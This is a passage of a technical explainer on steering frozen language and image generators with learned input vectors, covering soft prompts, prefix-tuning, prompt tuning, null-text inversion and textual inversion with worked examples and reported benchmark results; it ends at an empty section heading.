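# Steering a frozen generator with learned text embeddings: soft prompts, textual inversion and constraints such as orthonormality

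## What a frozen generator reads, and where learned vectors can be put

A generative model is a neural network that produces text or images. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training. People usually adapt such a model to a new purpose by training it further, which changes the weights. A family of methods that needs less computation keeps the weights fixed and optimises only a few of the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model receives in place of words. The model is then called a frozen generator, and the learned vectors steer its output.

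Language-model researchers took up the idea around 2021 under the name of soft prompts. Work on image models followed in 2022 with textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for an object or style from a few pictures. Later methods tune vectors around a prompt to raise the score from a reward model, a separate network that rates images. Learned vectors are attractive because they take little storage. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used Google's T5 language model, whose largest version has 11 billion weights. A soft prompt of five vectors for that version takes 20,480 numbers, so one copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own small file. Soft prompts are still in use. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (Xu, Chen and Chen, 2026) trained pools of them that push a frozen Qwen model towards different lines of reasoning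 on the same mathematics problem.

### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a fixed program that comes with the model, splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed dictionary. If every word in "a photo of a cat" is one token, the prompt becomes five integers, and both copies of "a" get the same one. The model looks up each integer in its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers per token. A token's row is its word embedding. In Google's Gemma-3-4B a row has 2,560 numbers, so the prompt becomes a grid of 5 by 2,560.

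From this point on, the model computes only with the rows, with no check that they came from the table. Every method in this field depends on this. The rows differ a good deal between models, so a vector learned for one model can't be used in another without some translation. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) reports that word embeddings have an average length of 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B.

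In a language model the five rows pass through a stack of layers whose main operation is attention. Each position computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from the positions it can read, which are itself and those to its left. It rescales the match scores to sum to one and uses them to weight an average of a third set of vectors, the values. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) explains that the top-layer vector at the last position gives the probability of every possible next token. A change to one input vector therefore spreads upward through the layers and rightward to all later tokens. The paper gives the example of a written prompt, where including "Barack" in the context makes "Obama" much more likely.

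### The longer route into an image

In an image generator, a text encoder, also a stack of attention layers, first turns the five word embeddings into the encoded prompt. This is again a sequence of vectors, but the vector at "cat" now also contains some information about "photo". Text encoders have grown since the first textual inversion work, whose model used BERT, a small language model from 2018. *SeFi-Image* (2026) takes the internal states of several layers of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, and joins them into the encoded prompt.

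Diffusion then makes the picture by repeated removal of noise. In training, the system adds a known amount of random noise to a compressed image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image, the step number and the encoded prompt. The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the prediction:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the true noise, z_t the noisy image at step t, c the encoded prompt and ε_θ the network's prediction. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes part of it until a clean image remains.

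The generator uses the encoded prompt at each of these steps. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) feeds it in through cross-attention, in which the queries come from image patches and the keys and values from the text vectors. *i1* (2026) compares this design with two others that put text and image vectors into a single sequence, one with shared weights and one with separate weights for each kind. In a joint sequence the text positions also attend to the image, so the text vectors change as they pass through the generator. According to *SHIFT* (2026), the Flux models also take in a single pooled text vector, which they combine with the step number and use to adjust the computation throughout.

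One more device matters here, because it gives learned vectors an extra way in. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, discarded the prompt at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At generation the system makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference. For the prediction without a prompt, image models read the encoded empty prompt, or unconditional embedding, written ∅. In the common notation the guided prediction is

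ε̃ = w · ε_θ(z_t, t, c) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)

and Stable Diffusion, the open image model in most of the early experiments, uses w = 7.5 by default. Suppose that for one number in the image the two predictions are 0.30 with the prompt and 0.20 without. The guided value is 7.5 × 0.30 − 6.5 × 0.20 = 0.95, well beyond either. A shift of 0.01 in the unconditional prediction alone moves the result by 0.065, so the empty prompt has a strong hold on the picture.

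### Why the input can be optimised when the weights are fixed

Every operation after the table lookup is differentiable, so a tiny change in an input vector produces a tiny, calculable change in the output. Given an error measured on the output, backpropagation can work back through the layers and compute how fast the error would change with each coordinate of the input. The weights can stay fixed because this calculation uses them without changing them. Tokens can't be adjusted this way because they are discrete, and there is no tiny step from "cat" to "dog".

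A toy model reads a vector v = (v₁, v₂) and outputs y = 2v₁ − v₂, where the weights 2 and −1 are frozen. The target output is 3, and v starts at (1, 1), the embedding of a real word.

- The output is 2 − 1 = 1, and the squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4.
- The gradient with respect to v is 2(y − 3) × (2, −1) = (−8, 4).
- With a step size of 0.05 the new vector is (1, 1) − 0.05 × (−8, 4) = (1.4, 0.8).
- The output is now 2.8 − 0.8 = 2, and the error has fallen from 4 to 1.

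The same backward pass could also supply a gradient for the two weights, which ordinary training would use but this procedure does not. In a real image model, each step picks a training picture, adds noise, measures the error in the predicted noise, and propagates that error back through the image network and the text encoder to the learned vector. Only a few hundred or thousand numbers change, but each step still requires a full backward pass through the model. The method also needs access to the weights, so it is suited to open models, or to closed models when used by their owners.

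A single learned input vector can encode a lot of information. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers optimised one such vector until a frozen language model reproduced a whole chosen text, token by token.

### Six places for a learned vector

What a vector can influence depends on how much of the computation comes after it.

1. A word slot. A placeholder token gets a learned word embedding, and the rest of the prompt stays ordinary text. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, did this for textual inversion. The text encoder mixes the vector with its neighbours, so the pseudo-word can appear in any sentence, and it affects only the prompts that contain it.

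2. The start of the input. A soft prompt stands before the word embeddings of whatever the user types. It influences every later position at every layer, for all inputs, but only indirectly: after the first layer the model's own computation has already reworked it.

3. Every layer. Prefix-tuning learns the internal activations of some extra positions at each layer and never lets the model compute them. The vectors act directly on deep layers as well as shallow ones. The price is a larger set of numbers to learn.

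4. The encoded prompt. Here the vectors enter after the text encoder. Ye, Wedel and Zhang (2025), in *IPGO*, place learned vectors before and after the prompt's encoded vectors. The encoder never reads the additions, so the prompt's own vectors stay exactly as they were, and the additions act only through the image generator's attention. An optimiser can also overwrite the encoded prompt itself, with worse consequences. When Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, tried this in order to reproduce a given photograph, the copy was good but its editability was poor: information about the whole picture had crowded into one or a few tokens, and changing a word no longer changed the matching part of the image.

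5. The unconditional embedding. Mokady and colleagues' preferred method leaves the prompt alone and optimises the encoded empty prompt. The vector acts through guidance on every prediction, and the words keep their meaning, so a user can reproduce a photograph and then edit it by editing its caption.

6. A separate vector for each denoising step. The same group found that one unconditional embedding for all steps struggled to converge. With a different one per step, the reconstruction came close to the best that the model's image compressor allows after 500 optimisation steps in all. Each vector corrects the path from noise to image at one moment only. The set fits one photograph and one starting noise, which makes it a poor vehicle for anything reusable.

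The newest image models may add to this list, because their text sequence includes fixed template tokens around the user's prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measures how much of the image tokens' attention goes to these template tokens.

### Real words fill little of the space

The toy model also shows the central difficulty, that many vectors can fit equally well. Every vector on the line 2v₁ − v₂ = 3 has zero error, including (1.8, 0.6), which is close to the starting word, and (10, 17), which is far from it. Plain gradient descent happens to end at (1.8, 0.6) here, but a real model has thousands of coordinates, nonlinear layers and noisy errors, and the optimiser may settle far from any input the model was trained on.

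A learned vector can land far from any word embedding, because the vocabulary uses only a small share of the directions available. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki, 2025) estimated how many independent directions a vocabulary uses from the distances between each word embedding and its five nearest neighbours. For Pythia-12B, an open language model, the estimate was about 122 out of 5,120. The method undercounts, since it gave only 130 for random vectors with 300 coordinates, but it gave 25 for comparable embeddings from the older Word2Vec, so undercounting alone does not explain the low estimates. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports a similar contrast with random vectors for a newer model. The vocabulary does not form a smooth sheet, however, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points to statistical tests of smoothness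 that raw word embeddings fail. "Plausible region" is therefore a safer name for the part of the space where vectors resemble those the model met in training.

Vectors that work can lie far from any real word embedding. Kielian and colleagues trained a single linear layer to turn slices of recorded speech into input vectors for Gemma-2-2B, a frozen text-only model. With these vectors, the model transcribed clean recordings with 3.24% of words wrong. Their median cosine similarity to the nearest real word embedding (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) was between 0.120 and 0.135, compared with 0.628 between a real word and its nearest other word. Only two of 12,000 speech vectors had a real word among their ten nearest neighbours. These vectors came from a trained layer, so the result does not transfer directly to vectors optimised one by one. But it shows that a frozen model can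 use inputs unlike any word well, and that success at a task is not evidence that a vector resembles a word embedding.

Trained vectors do not always move so far from their starting points. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), between 84% and 100% of them still had their starting word as nearest neighbour, although the soft prompt moved the model most of the way towards the behaviour of a specially trained expert. This does not prove that the vectors stayed close, because in a space this large a vector can move a long way without coming near any other word. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a learned token that began as the word "thing" ended far from it on Qwen and Gemma models but stayed close on OLMo, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. The distance seems to depend on the model as much as on the method.

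Outputs appear to be more stable when the vectors stay near a familiar prompt. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) moved seven instruction vectors in a Qwen3 model along a continuous path between prompts. The outputs changed gently near the familiar starting point and more sharply between instructions. Overly long vectors are a separate hazard. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found pseudo-words with vectors longer than 20, in a vocabulary where about 0.4 is normal. With such a vector, a request for a painting of a particular dog in a santa hat may produce the dog without the hat.

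## Learning a soft prompt for a task in a language model

A soft prompt does the job of a written instruction. Instead of writing "Decide whether this film review is positive or negative", the user collects reviews with their correct labels and lets an optimiser find vectors that make the frozen model produce those labels. The procedure is short:

1. Choose how many vectors to learn. Published experiments use anything from one to about a thousand.
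2. Give them starting values, either random numbers or the word embeddings of real words.
3. Place them before the word embeddings of a training input, run the model, and record the probability it gives to the correct output.
4. Backpropagate to the learned vectors and move them a small step in the direction that raises that probability.
5. Repeat over the training examples, and keep the version that does best on examples held out from training.

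### The likelihood objective

Let P be the grid of learned vectors, with m rows (one per vector) and d columns (the length of a word embedding in that model). Let x be a training input, y its correct output and θ the frozen weights. Training looks for the P that maximises

Σ log p_θ(y | P, x)

where the sum runs over all training examples. A language model writes its output one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product, and its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

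log p_θ(y | P, x) = Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | P, x, y_<t)

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the correct tokens before it. Suppose the correct output has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The log-likelihood is ln 0.5 + ln 0.8 ≈ −0.92. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.95, the log-likelihood rises to about −0.16. It would reach its maximum of 0 if the model gave each correct token a probability of 1.

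Ordinary fine-tuning maximises the same quantity and differs only in updating all the model's weights instead of the soft prompt. The objective also stays the same when the frozen model is an automated judge or a model that takes images as input. With a small change, it can be used to train a soft prompt to reproduce another model's behaviour instead of fitting labelled outputs.

A soft prompt of m vectors, each with d dimensions, has m × d parameters. In the largest T5 model d is 4,096, and Lester and colleagues used 100 vectors in most of their experiments, so the prompt has 409,600 parameters, about 0.004% of the model's 11 billion weights. At four bytes per parameter, the prompt takes 1.6 megabytes, while a fine-tuned copy of the model takes 42 gigabytes. Soft prompts reduce storage more than they reduce training time.

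### Prefix-tuning: learned activations at every layer

In 2021, Li and Liang used GPT-2 and BART, which are small by today's standards (GPT-2 Large has 774 million weights). In their preliminary trials, neither model could follow a plain instruction such as "summarize the following table in one sentence". Learned input vectors can be optimised without searching over discrete wordings, and learning activations at every layer gives the optimiser more values to adjust.

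Within a layer, later positions can use an earlier position only through its key and its value. A prefix of m positions is therefore a set of m learned keys and m learned values for each layer, which the model stacks on top of those it computes from the real text:

K̃ = [P_K ; K]  Ṽ = [P_V ; V]

Each real token attends to both the learned and the computed positions. In a model with L layers, a prefix has 2 × m × L × d parameters, so in a 32-layer model it has 64 times as many parameters as a soft prompt of the same length.

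*ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) compares soft prompts and prefix-tuning with ordinary prompting. When a written prompt contains worked examples, the model computes keys and values from their tokens at every layer. With a soft prompt, the model still computes the keys and values, but from learned vectors that need not match any real token. Prefix-tuning learns the keys and values directly. A prefix can therefore imitate any soft prompt of the same length, but most prefixes have no soft prompt that would produce them.

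The extra freedom made training unstable. When Li and Liang updated the prefix numbers directly, the result depended heavily on the learning rate and the starting values, and scores fell slightly. Their remedy was to stop treating those numbers as the parameters. They trained a smaller matrix P′, with one row per prefix position and 512 columns for their table task, and passed each row through a feedforward network that produced the full set of activations for that position:

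P[i] = MLP(P′[i])

Gradient descent then updated P′ and the network together. A plausible reason this helps is that the prefix vectors at all positions and layers depend on the same network weights, so they change in a coordinated way, but Li and Liang offered the technique as an empirical fix. After training, they computed P once, saved it, and discarded the network. The method needs many more parameters during training than at use.

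Their main test was table-to-text generation on E2E, a dataset of about 50,000 restaurant descriptions. The input is a small table ("name: Starbucks | type: coffee shop") and the output a sentence about it. BLEU, the usual score, measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many word sequences the output shares with human-written references. The published scores from Li and Liang separate the effect of depth from the effect of position:

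| What the optimiser may change | BLEU on E2E |
|---|---|
| A prefix with activations at every layer | 70.3 |
| All the weights (full fine-tuning) | 68.8 |
| Ten learned positions between input and output | about 67 |
| Ten learned vectors at the input layer only | 62.2 |

The last row is a soft prompt as described above, and it scored about eight points lower than the full prefix. Changing the position of the vectors made a smaller difference, about three points. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a prefix can influence both how the model reads the table and the sentence it writes, while vectors placed after the table can influence only the sentence.

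The prefix scored only slightly higher than full fine-tuning, so the two methods are about level on this task. It had a clearer advantage over adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted between the frozen ones. With both methods limited to 0.1% of the model's parameters, the prefix scored 4.1 BLEU points higher on average over three datasets. Training time fell much less than the number of trained parameters. An epoch on 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours, compared with 0.3 for full fine-tuning.

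Summarisation was harder for prefix-tuning than table-to-text. The test used XSUM, a set of 225,000 news articles averaging 431 words, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. BART scored 35.05 with a prefix of 0.1% of its parameters, 36.05 with a 2% prefix, and 37.25 with full fine-tuning. Longer prefixes improved scores up to about 10 positions for table-to-text and 200 for summarisation, and scores fell slightly beyond that. The prefix length therefore has to be chosen separately for each task.

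Prefix-tuning looked best when training data were scarce or the test data differed from them. In Li and Liang's low-data experiments, it beat fine-tuning on average in both tasks. It also did better on topics absent from training, for both articles and tables. WebNLG, one of the table datasets, is designed to test this. Its training tables cover nine subject categories, and half of its test set comes from five others. Prefix-tuning probably did better because fine-tuning on a narrow set of topics can overwrite the model's general abilities, while a prefix leaves them in place.

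### Prompt tuning and the size of the model

Lester and colleagues returned to the weakest design in that comparison, which learns vectors only at the input layer, and asked whether a larger model would make up for the lack of learned vectors at deeper layers. Their method, prompt tuning, needs no feedforward network during training, and it lets the model update the task vectors at each layer based on the input.

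They used five sizes of T5, from roughly 100 million weights to 11 billion, and trained a separate prompt for each of the eight language-understanding tasks in the SuperGLUE benchmark. T5 had learned to fill in blanks marked with special symbols and had never seen ordinary text without them. Before freezing the models, they therefore trained all five for another 100,000 steps on continuing plain text, once for all the tasks. They trained each prompt for 30,000 steps, with 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.3, 300 times T5's default for training all the weights.

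In the smaller models, prompt tuning scored far below full fine-tuning. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 11 billion weights prompt tuning matched even a stronger baseline, a single model trained on all eight tasks together. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a few worked examples in a written prompt, scored 71.8 on the benchmark. A prompt-tuned T5-Large, over 220 times smaller, scored higher. The team chose the best training checkpoint using the same development data on which it reported scores, so the absolute scores are probably a little high.

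Size also made the method more forgiving, as their variations on the standard set-up show:

- Length. They tried 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one, going past 20 brought only marginal gains, and going past 100 slightly hurt the larger models. The 11-billion model did well with a single vector.
- Starting values. Random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 gave the worst results. Embeddings of common words were better, and the embeddings of the task's own answer labels were best. At the largest size the differences vanished.
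- Pretraining. Without the extra text continuation, several mid-sized models never learned to output a valid label on many tasks and scored zero. They copied bits of the input or returned nothing. The largest model still worked.

As with prefix-tuning, freezing the weights helped when the test data came from a different source than the training data. The team trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested on other question sets. On textbook questions, prompt tuning scored 66.8 and full fine-tuning 54.3. On biomedical questions, prompt tuning led by only 1.2 points, and on DROP, which also draws on Wikipedia, fine-tuning scored 1.8 points higher. The benefit seems to depend on how much the test material differs from the training material.

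Because these prompts are so small, combining several also takes little extra memory. With the largest model, five prompts trained separately for the same tasks averaged 90.5 on SuperGLUE. The best of them scored 91.0, and a majority vote among the five scored 91.3. The vote requires only one copy of the model in memory, but the model must answer each question five times.

Prompt tuning appears to need more data than prefix-tuning. *From Weights to Activations*, a 2026 review of ways to adapt language models, reports that prefix-tuning beats fine-tuning when examples are few, while prompt tuning needs a substantial labelled set.

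### How the method fares on newer models

Soft prompts have mostly not become a standard tool, although the trend across T5 sizes suggested they would as models grew. Most users who want to adapt a model with little compute now choose LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that the model adds to them. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, that prompt tuning is often unstable and usually scores below LoRA. Prompt tuning does need far fewer parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, several methods that store a task in vectors use between 100 and 130,000 parameters, while LoRA uses more than 3 million. Researchers have tried to bring prompt tuning's scores closer to LoRA's by starting a new prompt from prompts trained on related tasks, or by adjusting the prompt to each input.

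Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, offer a mechanism for the decline. Earlier work had argued that a prefix can't change which tokens attend to which. They found that in deep models it changes this considerably and still performs badly. They blame competition inside the attention average. With a prefix, the output at a position becomes

o′ = (1 − α) · o + Σ_j α_j v_j

where o is the output the model would have produced without the prefix, v_j are the prefix values, α_j is the share of attention each one wins, and α is the sum of those shares. Whatever the prefix gains, the input loses. If all positions matched equally well, a prefix of 10 before an input of 90 tokens would take 10% of the attention. After 1,990 tokens of problem and reasoning it would take 0.5%, too little to steer much. A prefix of 200 before 100 tokens would take two thirds and crowd out the question.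 Training can raise a prefix's share above these figures, but it can't remove the trade.

This fits the older successes, where inputs and outputs were short, and it suggests trouble for models that now reason for thousands of tokens. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found that plain prefix-tuning did worse than LoRA on classification tasks with short answers. To fix this, they take the prefix out of the average and add a separate term, computed from the query by a trained matrix. In six tests with few examples, this beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 points and plain prefix-tuning by 29.4. But because it adds a trained matrix to each attention layer, the method is close to changing the weights.

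Other comparisons differ on the size of the gap and even on which method does better. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), a separate network takes a task description and produces either a prefix or a set of LoRA matrices for a frozen model. On the project's own benchmark, with equal storage and training compute, the model gave exactly correct answers 50.4% of the time with the prefixes and 56.5% with the LoRA matrices. Larger LoRA matrices reached 65.7%.

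Gupta and colleagues found the reverse when they trained per-layer prefixes of up to 1,024 positions on worked solutions and compared them with LoRA, full fine-tuning and prompt tuning. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, a frozen Qwen2.5-7B with a learned prefix scored 41.92%, higher than every alternative, and its answers were 34% shorter than those of the fully fine-tuned model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prefix reached 50% accuracy with 59% less training data than LoRA needed. Input-layer soft prompts gave only modest gains, as they had with an older model on E2E.

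GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The LoRA runs changed only the layers that compute keys and values, whereas many users apply LoRA to more layers. On AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the prefix did not improve the model's score, which stayed at about 13%. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to having removed every solution longer than 4,096 tokens from their training set.

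They also give a theoretical reason why a prefix might outperform LoRA, based on how many new directions each method can add to the values already available in one attention layer. LoRA can add no more than the rank of its matrices or the number of independent directions in the input, whichever is smaller. A prefix is limited only by its length, provided the layer has enough unused room. For example, if the input has 20 independent directions and the layer has enough room, LoRA matrices of rank 8 can add 8 new directions, while a prefix of 64 positions can add 64. This argument covers only what a method could express in a single layer. It doesn't show that gradient descent will find a good setting, and the competition for attention that Wang and colleagues describe still applies.

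In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) tested how much keys and values can carry in principle, without training a prefix. They fine-tuned three models of up to 8 billion weights on 12 narrow tasks, let each fine-tuned model read a prompt, and copied the resulting keys and values into the original model, which then wrote the answer. Habits such as always replying in German mostly transferred, but skills such as extracting structured records or parsing sentences mostly did not, which suggests that these skills depend on the changed weights while the model writes.

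Nobody had optimised those keys and values for the original model, so a trained prefix could well do more, and the science-question result suggests it sometimes does. Both findings are still compatible with the view that a prefix mainly brings out behaviour the frozen model already has. The gains on GPQA would then come from prompting the model to reason better, and the result on AIME would be flat because better prompting no longer helps there.

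### Training soft prompts to explore

If soft prompts are good at bringing out existing behaviour, they should suit a problem in reinforcement learning. Many reasoning models learn from verifiable rewards. The model writes solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Over time the model's solutions become more alike. It becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but several attempts together may solve fewer problems than before because they all make the same mistake.

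Xu and colleagues train soft prompts to counter this. They call the prompts prefixes, but each one is 32 vectors added only at the input layer. Each prompt in the pool starts as a written strategy for approaching a problem, drafted by GPT-5.4. One strategy begins by introducing variables and writing down equations, while another splits the problem into exhaustive cases. The model converts the text into word embeddings, which the optimiser then changes freely. The main experiments use two prompts, and the frozen models are Qwen models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion weights.

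Correct outputs are not available here in the form the likelihood objective needs, because many different solutions can be right. The training signal is a reward:

maximise the average of R(x, y) + β · log q(z | x, y)

R is 1 if the final answer y to problem x is correct and 0 otherwise. The second term is a bonus for solutions that show which prompt z produced them. A small classifier q takes the problem and the solution, without the soft prompt, and predicts z. If two prompts led to the same kind of solution, the classifier could do no better than chance, giving the right prompt a probability of 0.5, whose log is −0.69. If it gives the right prompt a probability of 0.9, the log is −0.11. The weight β is 0.01, so the difference is only 0.006, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

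The bonus can matter more than its size suggests. GRPO, the underlying algorithm, compares each solution with others to the same problem under the same prompt and divides by their spread. When all the solutions are right, or all are wrong, the correctness reward cancels out and only the bonus distinguishes them.

Training ran for 300 steps on the MATH collection of 7,500 competition problems. The table gives scores on 500 separate problems from the same source, with four attempts per problem. The first figure is the share of problems solved at least once, and the second is the average share of correct attempts.

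| Method | 1.5B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 49.6 / 32.9 | 52.0 / 30.0 | 58.6 / 33.7 |
| Written strategies, untrained | 50.2 / 34.4 | 51.2 / 27.5 | 59.8 / 33.6 |
| Soft prompts, correctness reward only | 49.4 / 34.8 | 57.6 / 43.5 | 66.4 / 40.2 |
| Soft prompts with the bonus | 60.0 / 42.3 | 69.2 / 50.5 | 67.2 / 41.0 |
| All weights trained | 60.2 / 47.6 | 69.2 / 59.8 | 74.2 / 65.3 |

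On the two smaller models, soft prompts with the bonus solved as many problems in four attempts as full training did. With more than four attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model solved more problems with soft prompts than with full training. Full training still had clearly higher average accuracy, so it is the better choice for a system that gets one try. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the bonus added 0.8 points, well within the standard error of about 2, and full training did better on both measures.

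The bonus may also contribute less than the table suggests. In a separate run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues trained a single soft prompt, so the classifier had nothing to distinguish and the bonus had no effect. The model still solved 58.6% of the problems, compared with 60.0% with two prompts and 58.4% with four. Reinforcement learning made a larger and steadier difference. A single prompt trained by reward averaged 40.3% correct, while a prompt trained by the likelihood objective on worked solutions averaged 28.5%, below the frozen model alone.

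Results on other tests were uneven. On AMC, a set of school competition problems, the untrained written strategies raised the 4-billion model's score from 54.1% to 67.4%, and training with the bonus then raised it only to 71.1%. Under DAPO, a different reinforcement learning algorithm, the bonus lowered the same model's AMC score from 69.1% to 65.0%. The 1.5-billion model's real gain on AMC was one point, from the frozen model's 68.22% to 69.22%. Xu and colleagues describe a jump from 46.04%, but in their tables that figure belongs to the fully trained model. Their tables show a largest improvement in average accuracy of 8.08 points over the same algorithm without the bonus, while their abstract gives the best improvement as 10.57 points.

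The evidence that the two prompts lead to different reasoning is more direct. On the 4-billion-parameter model, solutions under the equation prompt contained more algebra and arithmetic, while those under the case prompt contained more subgoals, backtracking and checking. With each prompt, the model solved some problems that it missed with the other. Training the prompts took between a sixth and a third of the GPU-hours of full training. However, someone has to write suitable starting strategies for each new field, and the 32 extra vectors take up room in the input every time the model runs.

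## Learning a new word from a few images: textual inversion

A written prompt is a poor way to pick out one particular object. Gal and colleagues showed annotators four pictures of an object and asked them to describe it well enough for an artist to recreate it, in at most 12 words or at most 30. An image model given these captions got the obvious features right but lost details such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Textual inversion replaces the caption with a learned word embedding. The embedding works much like a soft prompt, except that it is trained on pictures and serves as a noun. Researchers have since taught language models new words in a similar way.

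### The training loop

The user supplies three to five pictures of the subject, in different poses or against different backgrounds. The program then does the following:

1. Add a placeholder token, written S*, to the tokenizer's dictionary and give it a row in the embedding table.
2. Fill that row with the word embedding of a coarse one-word description, such as "cat" or "sculpture".
3. Pick one of the pictures and an amount of noise at random, and add the noise to the picture.
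4. Pick a neutral sentence at random from a fixed list, such as "a photo of a S*", "a rendition of the S*" or "a dark photo of the S*".
5. Run the frozen text encoder on the sentence and the frozen image network on the noisy picture, and measure the error in the predicted noise.
6. Backpropagate the error to the placeholder's row, move the row a small step, and return to step 3.

To learn a style, the program uses sentences such as "a painting in the style of S*". In symbols, the search is for

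v* = arg min_v E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y, v))‖²

where y is the neutral sentence and c(y, v) is its encoded prompt when the vector v fills the placeholder's slot. E is the average over pictures, sentences, noise and noise levels. This is the loss that trained the image model in the first place, with v as the only thing left to change.

The loss falls when the encoded prompt helps the network predict the image under the noise. If the pictures show a striped teapot in different places, a vector that conveys the stripes helps with all of them, but one that conveys a kitchen table helps only with those taken in the kitchen. Varied backgrounds therefore push the vector towards what the pictures share.

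Gal and colleagues used a latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion weights and trained for 5,000 steps on two V100 graphics processors, with four pictures per processor at each step. They multiplied the base learning rate of 0.005 by the number of processors and pictures per processor, for an effective rate of 0.04. Learning one subject took about two hours. Later runs are shorter. Kim, Park and colleagues train for 500 steps on one A6000 processor, which takes about 7 minutes with Stable Diffusion XL and 30 with SANA 1.5, a model from 2025. Their directional variant fixes the vector's length and learns only its direction. Both methods produce a tiny embedding, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes.

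### Why the vector enters before the text encoder

Because the learned vector goes in as a word embedding, the frozen encoder processes S* like any other noun. In "an oil painting of a S* hanging on the wall", the encoder mixes information about oil paint and walls into the vector at that position. Gal and colleagues found that the model could also apply its existing information about the kind of object. For example, it could generate images of a learned bowl with food in it, although the vector had been trained only to reproduce the original pictures.

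Optimising the encoder's output directly would probably reproduce the images more accurately and faster. Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2023) considered this in *A Neural Space-Time Representation for Text-to-Image Personalization* but judged it impractical, because the encoder would never process the subject together with the other words. Mokady and colleagues had run into the same problem when they optimised the encoded prompt for a single photograph.

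The loss used to learn a vector matters as much as where the vector enters the model. An earlier method, PALAVRA, also learned pseudo-words, but it used them to find an object in a collection of pictures. That task only requires a vector to distinguish, for example, one mug from other mugs. When Gal and colleagues generated images from PALAVRA's vectors, the beach or moon named in the prompt appeared, but the object was wrong and the images were visibly corrupted.

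### Scoring likeness and obedience

A useful pseudo-word must produce images that resemble the subject and also follow the rest of the prompt. Gal and colleagues scored both with CLIP, a model that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space, where the vectors for an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions.

- For reconstruction, they generated 64 images from "a photo of S*" and took the average cosine similarity between these and the training pictures.
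- For editability, they used prompts such as "a photo of S* on the moon", "an oil painting of S*" and "Elmo holding a S*". They generated 64 images per prompt, averaged the image vectors, and compared the average with the vector for the prompt without the placeholder ("a photo of on the moon").

Two artificial extremes provide the reference scores. The reference for reconstruction comes from a system that returns the training images regardless of the prompt, and the reference for editability comes from one that follows the prompt but ignores the subject.

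On reconstruction, a single learned vector scored about as well as the training pictures themselves. This sounds better than it is. CLIP mostly registers what kind of thing a picture shows and is less sensitive to exact shape, as Gal and colleagues point out. Editability separated the variants more clearly:

- Two or three vectors for one subject reconstructed it about as well as one vector and edited considerably worse. Adding the second vector after 2,000 steps and the third after 4,000, so that the first would learn the essentials, did not beat the single vector either.
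- A closeness penalty adds the distance between v and the coarse word's embedding to the loss, so that the vector cannot wander far from "cat". Editability rose and likeness fell.
- A base learning rate of 0.0001 also kept the vector near real words, with the same effect. A rate of 0.02 did the reverse.
- The annotators' captions, used in place of S*, did badly on likeness and also on editability. Gal and colleagues suspect that a long description draws the model's attention away from the requested setting.

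More training pictures do not help beyond a point. In a test that used between 1 and 25 pictures of one headless sculpture, about five gave the best result. Larger sets moved the learned vector further from the embeddings of real words and improved the likeness very little. A test on one object is weak evidence for a general rule, but later users have mostly kept to about five pictures.

A user study tested whether human judgments matched the CLIP scores. In one questionnaire, participants ranked the output of five models by similarity to four training pictures. In the other, they ranked the output by fit to a text such as "a photo on the beach". Each questionnaire drew 600 responses, and the rankings showed the same trade-off as the CLIP scores.

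Alaluf and colleagues later found a weakness in asking the two questions separately. A painting that leaves out the subject can still fit the text very well, even though no user would want it. So they asked people for one rating covering both.

### Why likeness costs obedience

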